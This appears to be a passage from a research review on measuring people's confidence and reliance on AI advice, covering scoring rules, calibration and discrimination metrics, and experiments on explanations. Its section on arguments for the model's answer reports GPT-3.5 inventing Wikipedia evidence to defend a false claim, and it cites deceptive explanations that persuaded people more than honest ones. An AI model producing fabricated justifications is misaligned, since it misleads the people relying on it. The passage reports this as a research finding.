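Bets are also hard to convert into probabilities. If a participant is 70% sure of a decision, each cent they bet earns them 0.4 cents on average (0.7 − 0.3). A 5-cent bet earns 2 cents on average and a 10-cent bet earns 4, so someone who only wants to maximize their earnings should bet the full 10 cents whenever they are more than 50% sure. A 5-cent bet therefore reflects the person's dislike of losing money as well as their confidence.

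### When to ask, and whether to give feedback

Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how confident they were before they chose their own answer, and Marusich and colleagues asked afterwards. Asking first makes people assess the model's answer before they act on it. Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people making a decision often skip the explanation, and an early confidence question gives them a reason to read it. The explanation may then seem more useful than it would be to people who are free to ignore it.

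Asking about confidence after the decision avoids interfering with it, but having made a choice can affect how confident people feel. Steyvers and colleagues cite psychological research in which people overrated an option once they had chosen it. Neither team varied the order, so their results do not show how much it matters. A researcher can also ask twice, before and after showing the explanation, to measure how much each person's confidence changes. But people may stick to their first number to seem consistent, or change it because they think the researcher expects them to.

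Feedback after each trial lets participants learn how reliable the model is. If they discover that it is right 70% of the time, they can say 70% for every answer and be perfectly calibrated without reading any explanations. Feedback also makes each response depend on earlier trials. In the betting game, participants could react to the five confident errors only because the researchers revealed them.

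In ordinary use, people often don't find out whether an answer was right, or find out much later. An experiment without feedback is closer to ordinary use, while feedback suits research on how people get to know a system. If researchers give feedback, they should compare early trials with late ones, because an average over the whole session mixes first impressions with what people have learned.

Marusich and colleagues gave feedback after every decision, which may have helped people judge their own performance. Participants were right more often when they were more confident, especially on the income task, and there was no evidence that explanations changed this. Because every group saw the model's predictions, the experiment can't show whether AI help makes people better or worse at judging their own performance. Hong and Roth's results give some cause for concern, since explanations made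 their volunteers much more confident but barely more accurate.

People's opinion of their own knowledge may not predict how well they judge a model's answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on similar questions in each topic. Those who expected to get more than half right were not reliably better at judging the model's answers.

### Rewarding honest reports

Steyvers and colleagues paid participants the same amount regardless of the probabilities they reported. Flat pay gives participants no financial reason to lie, but also no financial reason to think hard about whether they are 60% or 80% sure. A bonus can give them a reason to think harder, but the obvious formula encourages exaggeration. If people gain a cent for every percentage point they assign to a right answer and lose a cent for every point they assign to a wrong one, someone who is 70% sure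 earns the most on average by reporting 100%, because each extra point is more likely to gain a cent than lose one.

The *Brier score* avoids this by squaring the error. If a participant reports a probability *r* that an answer is right, the score is (1 − *r*)² when the answer is right and *r*² when it is wrong. Lower scores are better. For someone who believes that the probability is 0.7, the expected score is:

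0.7(1 − *r*)² + 0.3*r*² = 0.21 + (*r* − 0.7)²

The right-hand side is smallest when *r* is 0.7, because the squared term is then zero. An honest report has an expected score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. The same algebra works for any belief, so people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called *proper*.

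The Brier score has two weaknesses as a basis for payment. First, it barely penalizes slight misreporting. A participant who is 70% confident but reports 0.8 instead of 0.7 adds only 0.01 to their expected score, which costs them one cent if the bonus is a dollar minus the score. Second, it gives cautious people a reason to report 0.5, which guarantees a score of 0.25, while an honest 0.7 leads to either 0.09 or 0.49.

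*The Binarized Scoring Rule* (Hossain and Okui, 2013) addresses the second weakness by paying people in chances to win a fixed prize. The researcher draws a random number, and the participant wins if their error score is smaller. With the Brier score and a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of winning is one minus the score. Since participants either win the prize or don't, their attitude to risk should no longer affect the confidence they report.

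### When explaining the incentives backfires

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether this rule produces honest reports. They told students the odds that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten, and asked for the probability of red. The honest report was the number the students had just read. Students could win $8, and the researchers told all of them that accurate reports gave the best chance of winning it.

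One group of 60 also saw the exact chances of winning for each possible report. The table shows these chances, along with the overall chance of winning if the true probability is 80%.

| Reported probability of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
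| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Students who saw these figures gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% in a group that did not see them. When the true probability was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%. In the group with the figures, false reports leaned towards 50%. The table shows why this is tempting. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the chance of winning by 5 points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, while the overall chance falls by only one point. Some students wrote that they had stayed at or near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance whichever urn it was.

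Results from two further groups support the view that the figures caused the problem. Participants in one group started without the figures but learned their chances of winning after each round, and their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. The other group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for any report. That group's rate was 32.5%, so misunderstanding the odds seems to be only part of the reason. Danz and colleagues also saw more false reports when they explained the incentives of the older quadratic rule, which pays money according to the Brier score.

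A pull towards 50% would make the effect of explanations on confidence look smaller than it is. Suppose an explanation raises people's real confidence in right answers from 60% to 80%, but a third of participants always report 50%. Average reported confidence would then rise from about 57% to 70%, a measured effect of 13 points instead of 20. Overconfident people would also look better calibrated than they are.

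Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa, in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. This supports the original calculations but adds no data from new participants. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, ran a new test with online participants. Participants made larger errors under the binarized rule than when asked without any incentive, and the rule took them more time and effort. Being good at reasoning about probabilities did not reduce the errors.

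These results are a reason to be wary of elaborate payment rules, but the main comparisons used probabilities that participants had just been given. Judging a model's answer takes effort, and people may put in less if nothing depends on their report. Danz and colleagues also tested a harder task, in which students had to update the odds after seeing balls drawn from the urn. Among students given the full figures, 33% of reports were off by more than 15 points, compared with 25% to 28% in most other groups. The figures still seemed to do harm, though less than in the main comparisons. Danz and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people reported their beliefs more accurately with incentives than without.

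Researchers who want to pay for honest reports can describe the method without including the table of chances. When Danz and colleagues described the procedure in words but gave no figures, the rate of false reports was 24.5%, close to the 21.7% in the group that got no description. That group could ask for the details at the end, but only one of its 60 members did. A simpler option for online experiments is to pay a bonus for correct decisions, which gives people a reason to read the explanation, and to ask how confident they are without tying payment to their answer.

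## Scoring confidence and acceptance

Researchers can score participants' confidence ratings for calibration (whether the ratings match the share of answers that are right) and for discrimination (whether they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones). A person can do well on one and badly on the other, so an explanation that improves one may not improve the other.

### Two participants and ten answers

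The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its answers that were right:

ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

An ECE of 0 is perfect. For discrimination, many researchers use the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

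AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

An AUC of 1 means every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one. Someone who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones will score about 0.5.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. Participant A gives every answer a 60% chance of being right. Participant B gives each of the six right answers a 95% chance and each of the four wrong ones a 75% chance.

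A's answers all fall into one bin, where the average confidence is 60% and 60% of the answers are right, so A's ECE is 0. But all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties, so A's AUC is 0.5. B's confidence is 5 points too low on the right answers and 75 points too high on the wrong ones, so B's ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. B is more confident in the right answer in all 24 pairs, so B's AUC is 1.

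| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.33 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.227 |

The Brier score, which is the average squared error, is 0.24 for A and 0.2265 for B. It starts from 0.24, the score of someone who always states the model's overall accuracy, then adds a penalty for poor calibration and subtracts a reward for telling answers apart. A gets neither, while B gets a penalty of 0.2265 and a reward of 0.24. A researcher who reports only the Brier score would miss that A is well calibrated but can't tell right answers from wrong ones, while B can tell them apart but is poorly calibrated.

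An explanation should help people tell wrong answers from right ones, as participant B did. People only need to know the model's overall accuracy to do what A did, and no adjustment of A's ratings would reveal which answers are wrong. B rated the four wrong answers at 75%, which is far too high, but a little feedback could teach B that. Without it, someone with B's ratings who accepts every answer they consider more likely right than wrong would accept all four errors.

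### Ties, bins and small samples

Counting ties as half matters because people tend to give round numbers, which makes ties common. Steyvers and colleagues' printed formula gives credit only when the right answer got strictly higher confidence. By that formula, participant A would have an AUC of 0, the same as someone who is always more confident in the wrong answer. The problem is worse on coarse scales. If a participant can only say yes or no, and accepts five of six right answers and two of four wrong ones, the AUC is 0.67 with half credit for ties and 0.42 without, which looks worse than guessing.

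This could affect a main result of that study. Participants' confidence in the language models' answers had an average AUC of 0.59 to 0.60 when they read the models' ordinary explanations, while the models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. If the analysis followed the formula literally, it understated the human scores, since people's ratings tie more often than a model's probabilities do. But ties would have to make up roughly 30% to 40% of all pairs to explain the whole gap, which is unlikely.

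A more serious weakness of ECE is that it needs many answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated participant judges 20 answers, four each at 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence. With only four answers in the 70% bin, the share that is right can be 50% or 75%, but not 70%. Chance alone gives this participant an average ECE of about 0.18, and doubling the number of answers only reduces it to about 0.12. An equally well-calibrated participant who says 70% for all 20 answers gets about 0.08. An explanation that leads people to use more of the scale, which they must do to tell right answers from wrong ones, can therefore raise a participant's ECE even when their calibration has not changed.

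The choice of bins can matter even more. Suppose participant C judges the same ten answers and gives 50% confidence to the six right ones and 75% to the four wrong ones. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, C's average confidence is 60%, 60% of the answers are right, and the ECE is a perfect 0. With bins 10 points wide, the ECE is 0.60. Wide bins let errors cancel out, while narrow bins contain too few answers to estimate accuracy reliably. Researchers should choose the bins before seeing the data and check whether another choice would change the result.

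Pooling ratings from many participants puts more ratings in each bin. Steyvers and colleagues did this for ECE because each person had rated only 40 answers. However, a pooled ECE may not describe anyone in the group. If one person says 70% about answers that are right 90% of the time, and another says 70% about answers that are right half the time, their pooled ratings look perfectly calibrated.

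Pooling distorts AUC too. Suppose one participant says 60% for wrong answers and 70% for right ones, while another says 80% and 90%. Each has an AUC of 1, but if they judged equal numbers of right and wrong answers, their pooled AUC is 0.75, because the second person's wrong answers got higher confidence than the first person's right ones. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this by computing AUC for each participant and then averaging. Each person's AUC is noisy when they give few answers, but unlike ECE, it is not biased by small samples.

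The researchers acknowledge that ECE can underestimate the true error, but argue that this matters little because they were comparing ECEs. Their argument requires the distortion to be about the same on both sides of the comparison, so it fails if one group gave more answers than the other or used more of the scale.

ECE also does not show whether people were overconfident or underconfident. If an explanation moves a group's average confidence from 15 points too low to 15 points too high, the ECE is 0.15 both before and after. Subtracting the share of answers the model got right from the average confidence shows the direction. B's average confidence was 87% and the model was right 60% of the time, so B was overconfident by 27 points.

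A simpler summary of discrimination is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. For B this is 20 points. Participant D says 90% for all six right answers and for three of the wrong ones, but 10% for the fourth. The difference is again 20 points, although D caught only one error out of four and has an AUC of only 0.63. The difference also depends on how people use the scale. Someone who says 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one has separated them perfectly, but the difference is one point. In HIVE, the average confidence ratings for GradCAM on birds were 2.9 for right answers and 2.8 for wrong ones. Without the individual ratings, a reader can't tell whether everyone was slightly more confident in right answers or a few people were much more confident.

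### Sensitivity and the tendency to accept

When participants only accept or reject answers, researchers can use two measures from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint sounds or lights. The theory assumes that each answer feels more or less plausible to the participant. Right answers feel more plausible on average, but the two kinds overlap, and the participant accepts everything above some cut-off. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average plausibility of right and wrong answers. The *criterion*, written *c*, is the position of the cut-off:

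d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

*c* = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A negative criterion means they lean towards accepting answers.

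The table applies these formulas to two of the HIVE agreement studies by Kim and colleagues, and to the three groups from the bird experiment by Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen.

| Experiment and explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIVE, GradCAM heatmaps | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| HIVE, ProtoPNet prototypes | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
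| Nguyen and colleagues, none | 90% | 59% | 1.05 | −0.75 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, similar photos | 96% | 67% | 1.31 | −1.10 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, matching patches outlined | 86% | 47% | 1.16 | −0.50 |

In HIVE, people accepted right answers almost equally often with GradCAM and ProtoPNet, but they were much better at rejecting wrong answers with ProtoPNet, and its d′ is more than three times as high. A researcher who looked only at right answers would miss this difference. However, scores on wrong answers varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 24 points for GradCAM and 36 for ProtoPNet. With 50 people per study, part of the difference in d′ could be chance.

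The other three rows show that d′ can disagree with the share of correct judgements. The group with similar photos came last of the three by that share but first by d′. This happens because z changes quickly near 100%. Accepting 96% of right answers instead of 90% adds 0.47 to d′, while accepting 67% of wrong answers instead of 59% subtracts only 0.21. Whether those 6 points should raise d′ so much depends on whether plausibility follows a normal curve, which nobody can check from two percentages. Researchers should therefore report the two acceptance rates as well.

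A lenient criterion can be the best choice. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the best criterion is the natural logarithm of (share of answers that are wrong ÷ share that are right), divided by d′. For a model that is right 90% of the time and a person with ProtoPNet's d′ of 0.53, this is about −4, which in practice means accepting every answer, and only people with a higher d′ have good reason to reject some.

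Pooling participants distorts d′, as it does AUC. If two participants each have a d′ of 1, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1, their average acceptance rates are 62% for right answers and 38% for wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only 0.62. The HIVE values in the table come from averages like these, so they may be too low. Computing d′ for each person avoids this, but someone who accepts every right answer they see has an infinite d′, because z(100%) is infinite. This happens often in short experiments. A person who accepts right answers 90% of the time will accept all ten in about a third of sessions with ten right answers. Researchers usually correct for this by adding half an acceptance and one answer to the count, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

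Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately can prevent a false claim of success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised people's "appropriate reliance" on AI advice by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations seem to have made people follow the advice more in general. When the AI was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct from incorrect advice. It found no sign that explanations affected people's willingness to follow advice differently when the advice was right than when it was wrong, although its test could have missed a small difference.

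### Answers before and after the advice

Acceptance rates have a blind spot when participants give their own answers. If the participant and the AI both choose "genuine" for a hotel review, the researcher can't tell whether the participant relied on the AI or would have said "genuine" anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore recommend asking for an answer, showing the advice and asking again. They set aside every question on which the first answer already matched the advice and compute two ratios from the rest:

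- *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ended up with the right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
- *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept their right answer, out of all cases in which their first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Suppose a participant answers 40 yes-or-no questions. The participant initially gets 24 right, and the AI gets 28 right. Both are right on 18 questions and both are wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on another 10, and the participant switches to the AI's answer on 7 of these, so RAIR is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.70. Only the participant is right on the last 6, and they keep their answer on 3 of these, so RSR is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.50. If the participant changes no answers on the questions where they and the AI agreed, they finish with 18 + 7 + 3 = 28 right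 answers, the same as the AI alone.

Now suppose that, with an explanation, the same participant switches to the AI's answer in 9 of the 10 cases and keeps their own in 2 of the 6. RAIR rises to 0.90, RSR falls to 0.33 and the final score is 29. The score suggests a small improvement, but the two ratios show that it came from following the AI more often, which also meant abandoning one more right answer. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports that in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, with 200 participants, RAIR was higher with explanations that highlighted features of the input, and RSR did not change significantly.

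Schemmer and colleagues also have an ethical reason for wanting the first answer. A doctor who would have found a cancer but dismisses it on the AI's advice has been harmed by that advice, unlike a doctor who would have missed it anyway. A final score counts each case as one wrong answer.

The ratios have practical drawbacks. Each uses only part of the data (10 and 6 of the 40 questions in this example), and both are undefined for a participant who never disagrees with the AI. Asking for a first answer also makes participants think about the problem before they see the advice, which users of a real system may not do.

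### Judging the decision instead of the outcome

Both the ratios and the acceptance rates count following the AI as appropriate only if the AI turns out to be right. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) explicitly say that people should follow the advice if and only if it is correct. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that nobody can meet this standard except by luck. If the AI is right 95% of the time on a given type of question and the participant is right 60% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

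They add that the usual definition can contradict itself. When people with an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they appear to rely on it too little, because they would have done better by following it more. Yet in several such experiments, most of the errors came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much. The usual definition also treats all mistakes alike, whether the AI was slightly less likely than the participant to be right or much less likely.

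In their alternative, Guo and colleagues define a person's *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They then compare the person's score with what an ideal decision-maker would get by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's. This decision-maker makes perfect use of the information on the screen but doesn't know the outcome. There are four scores to compare:

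- The *baseline* is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- The *benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's expected score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the participant did.
- The *behavioural score* is what the participant actually got.

The gap between the two benchmarks is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and the participant's score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is the most that combining person and AI could gain.

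In the example with 40 questions, always following the AI gives a baseline score of 28. For simplicity, suppose the ideal decision-maker could tell who was right in all 16 disagreements, so the benchmark is 34 and the possible gain is 6. Without the explanation, the participant followed the AI in 10 disagreements. The AI was also right in 10, so the reliance loss is 0. But they were not the same 10, and the discrimination loss is (34 − 28) ÷ 6, or 100%. With the explanation, the participant followed the AI in 13 disagreements. The best possible score at that rate is 31, so the reliance loss is (34 − 31) ÷ 6, or 50%, and the discrimination loss is (31 − 29) ÷ 6, or 33%.

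Guo and colleagues used this breakdown to reanalyse an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had suggested that explanations failed to help with law school admission questions because people relied on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but found that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce that loss. On this evidence, people needed help to see which answers to doubt, and making them more sceptical in general would have achieved little.

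The reanalysis of a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews showed that the ideal decision-maker would have gained hardly anything from people's own answers, because the AI was so much better. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether people and AI do better together. People who heard how accurate the AI was had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw heatmaps. This is odd, because an overall accuracy figure is the same for every review and cannot show which answers are wrong. The measure may partly explain the result, because people who heard the accuracy also followed the AI most often, and the more often someone follows the AI, the fewer choices they have left to get wrong. Someone who always follows it has a discrimination loss of zero, even if they cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

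Schemmer and colleagues wrote before Guo and colleagues but answer part of the objection. They accept that if an AI's errors follow no pattern that people can detect, people should go with whichever is better on average, the AI or their own judgment. Their ratios are for AIs with systematic errors, where judging case by case can help. They also argue against maximizing how often people follow AI advice, because someone who always follows it can't do better than the AI.

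The reply is weaker for non-experts, who may be unable to detect errors that a specialist would recognize as systematic. If a participant cannot tell that the AI is wrong, a low RSR reflects the difficulty of the question, and only a comparison with the group that saw no explanation can show whether the explanation made a difference.

The decision-theoretic approach, like the ratios, needs a first answer from each participant, and it allows only a choice between that answer and the AI's. Its benchmark, the performance of an ideal decision-maker, is also hard to estimate. If every question is unique, researchers can't tell from the data how often the AI is right on a given kind of question, and a calculation that treats the observed outcomes as known in advance overstates how well the ideal decision-maker would do. Guo and colleagues used that calculation as an upper limit and checked their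 conclusions with a lower limit, calculated by grouping similar questions. They also concede that discrimination loss doesn't show whether people misjudged the AI or themselves.

Guo and colleagues assume that an explanation only reworks the problem and the AI's answer, so it cannot help the ideal decision-maker, who has already used both perfectly. That is reasonable for a heatmap, which a computer derives from the photo and the model, but not for the Wikipedia sentences in the experiment by González and colleagues, which gave people facts that the question did not contain. When an explanation adds information in this way, the benchmark should be higher with the explanation than without it.

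Their third reanalysis concerns asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation. It uses a 2021 experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the recommendation straight away. Asking people to answer first, which both approaches depend on, can thus change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

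### What researchers report

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, April 2026) reviews experiments on appropriate reliance published since 2018. A search of two databases returned 729 results, of which 22 met the review's criteria. Ten of these studies counted how often people followed right and wrong advice, ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and two used Cabitza and colleagues' approach, which compares the odds that the AI helps with the odds that it harms. The most common measure was final accuracy (16 studies), followed by overreliance (13), RAIR (10), RSR (9) and underreliance (8).

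Five of the 13 studies that measured overreliance did not measure underreliance. An explanation that made people reject every AI output would look like a success if judged on overreliance alone. The review's list of measures does not include ECE, AUC or d′, partly because its search terms centred on reliance and would have missed many studies of confidence.

Even the same word can refer to different quantities. The table scores the imaginary participant from the earlier example on several measures from the review. Some, such as the switch fraction, also appear in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

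| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that are right | 70% | 72.5% |
| Final answers that match the AI's (agreement fraction) | 85% | 92.5% |
| Disagreements that end with the AI's answer (switch fraction) | 62.5% | 81% |
| Disagreements that end with the right answer | 62.5% | 69% |
| RAIR | 70% | 90% |
| RSR | 50% | 33% |
| Overreliance: wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 75% | 83% |
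| Overreliance: right answers abandoned, out of all disagreements | 19% | 25% |

Without the explanation, this person's overreliance is 75% under one definition and 19% under the other. The review gives the first definition in its description of the older approach and the second in its list of formulas. A paper could present the explanation as helpful by reporting the first, fourth and fifth rows, or as harmful by reporting the last three.

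Misprinted formulas add to the confusion. In the review's list of formulas, the top and bottom of the RSR fraction are identical, so everyone would score 100%. *Knowing About Knowing* has the correct version. The review also prints the *weight of advice* upside down. This measure is used for tasks with numerical answers, and it divides the distance a person moved towards the advice by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who goes from 40 to 50 after advice of 60 should score 0.5, but the printed formula gives 2. The appendix of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) defines both of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios correctly in words but labels both formulas RAIR.

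Researchers could spare readers most of these problems by publishing a few counts for each condition. In a yes-or-no task, the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Readers could calculate every row of the table from the number of cases in each combination.

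## What static explanations do to people's judgement

A static explanation works as intended if people who see it accept more of the model's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. In many experiments, they accept more right answers and more wrong ones. If the model is right more often than not, accepting more of its answers will usually raise people's accuracy, so an explanation can look useful even though people got no better at catching errors.

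### More belief in right and wrong answers alike

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found signs of this pattern with a recent model. The 240 participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars from a German website were reasonable or too high. They saw each car's photos and specifications, along with advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Half also read the model's explanation of its advice.

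Explanations significantly increased how often participants followed correct advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants also followed slightly more of the wrong advice, but that increase may be due to chance. Overall, they made about 3 percentage points more correct decisions. These rates imply a gain of only about 1 point if half of the advice had been wrong. The best group was right 66.9% of the time, so every group would have done better by following all the advice. When participants overruled the model, they introduced an error about twice as often as they fixed one.

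Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. GPT-4o predicted students' results and people's incomes, and was right roughly 70% of the time. One group of 80 people saw only the prediction. Three other groups of 80 also read an explanation that GPT-4o wrote in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanation appeared word by word to discourage skipping.

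Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would lower it. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and an unplanned analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive style did not increase reliance further, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

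The same pattern appeared with older models. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 Prolific workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims came from a game in which people use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. Sixteen participants saw only the claims. Another 16 also saw a verdict and explanation from GPT-3.5, which had relevant Wikipedia passages and was right about 78% of the time.

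People who saw the explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 59% for people who saw only the claims. But when the model was wrong, their accuracy was 35%, compared with 49% without help. The experiment had no group that saw the verdict without the reasons, so it cannot show how much of this effect came from the explanation.

The table compares these results with three from earlier experiments. Each cell gives the share of answers that people accepted without the explanation, then with it.

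| Experiment | Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | Written reasons | 69.9% → 74.6% | 60.0% → 62.3% |
| Si and colleagues | Verdict with written reasons | 61% → 87% | 51% → 65% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Similar photos | 90% → 96% | 59% → 67% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Matching patches outlined | 90% → 86% | 59% → 47% |
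| González and colleagues | Spoken sentence from Wikipedia | 76% → 85% | 40% → 34% |

Some of these comparisons are cleaner than others. In the second row, people without the explanation had not seen the model's verdict, so "accepted" means they reached the same verdict on their own. Nguyen and colleagues gave each group a different classifier, and González and colleagues' comparison group heard the model's confidence. Still, in the first four rows, acceptance of right and wrong answers moved in the same direction. Only the sentence from Wikipedia raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, as an explanation should.

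### Arguments for whatever answer the model gave

A language model that has given a wrong answer will usually go on to write an argument for it. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, though they tested neither. The first is that these models generate text piece by piece, and each piece has to fit what came before, so once the text contains an answer, the most likely continuation supports it. The second is that developers train models on people's choices between responses, and people tend to choose longer and more detailed ones, so training could favour convincing explanations whether or not the answer is right.

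Such arguments can include invented evidence. One claim in the fact-checking experiment was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager, when he actually ranks fifth. Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to explain why the claim was true, and it wrote that, according to Wikipedia, he ranks third. It gave the correct rank when they asked why the claim was false. A reader who sees only the first explanation cannot know that the model could have written the second.

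Deceptive explanations can be more convincing than honest ones. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which a model's deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than its honest ones did.

Si and colleagues tested an obvious remedy by giving another 16 people two explanations of every claim, one supporting it and one refuting it. These people were 56% accurate on claims the model had got wrong, compared with 35% for people who saw the one-sided explanation. On claims the model had got right, they were 73% accurate, compared with 87% for the one-sided group. Both differences were significant.

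Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way whatever the model's error rate, the one-sided explanation would give higher accuracy whenever the model was right more than 60% of the time. Most models people use are right more often than that, but someone who cares more about avoiding false beliefs than about missing true ones might still prefer to see both sides.

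The people who saw both sides also did not see the model's verdict, which alone may explain why they accepted fewer errors. In their written comments, people most often said that they had chosen the stronger argument. In about a quarter of cases, they noticed that both explanations pointed to the same answer. For example, GPT-3.5 was supposed to defend the false claim that only one original sled prop from *Citizen Kane* had been verified and sold, but both of its explanations acknowledged more than one sled. A model that is better at defending false claims would give readers fewer clues like this.

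### Length and confident wording

People who cannot check an argument may judge it by its length or tone. Steyvers and colleagues varied both. Their 301 participants judged either answers by GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions or answers by GPT-4o mini to trivia questions.

In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models normally wrote. The participants' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than guessing (an AUC of about 0.6), and much less well than the models' own confidence (0.75 to 0.78), which participants never saw. The researchers measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer or, for trivia, the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The models therefore had some information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations barely conveyed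 it.

Participants also overestimated how often the answers to the exam questions were right. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of them right. Participants who expected the models' usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. That expectation does not explain the participants' low AUC, which depends only on how they ranked the answers.

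In the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation for 179 other people, combining three levels of stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure") with three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a typical short one had 34. The shortest versions gave no reasons, only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

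People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was long (about a hundred words) than when it was short, and more confident with a short one than with none. But the long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, and the statistical test favoured no difference. Both values are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's real confidence, so "I am sure" was often attached to a doubtful answer.

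In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied tone in reasoning about moral questions. They recruited 800 people on Mechanical Turk and gave each one a picture, a short description of a situation and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers had inserted an error into some of the reasoning. They also edited the tone, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some versions and "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others.

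Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases when the tone was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Tone hardly affected how much they agreed with the model's verdict or trusted it. Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny.

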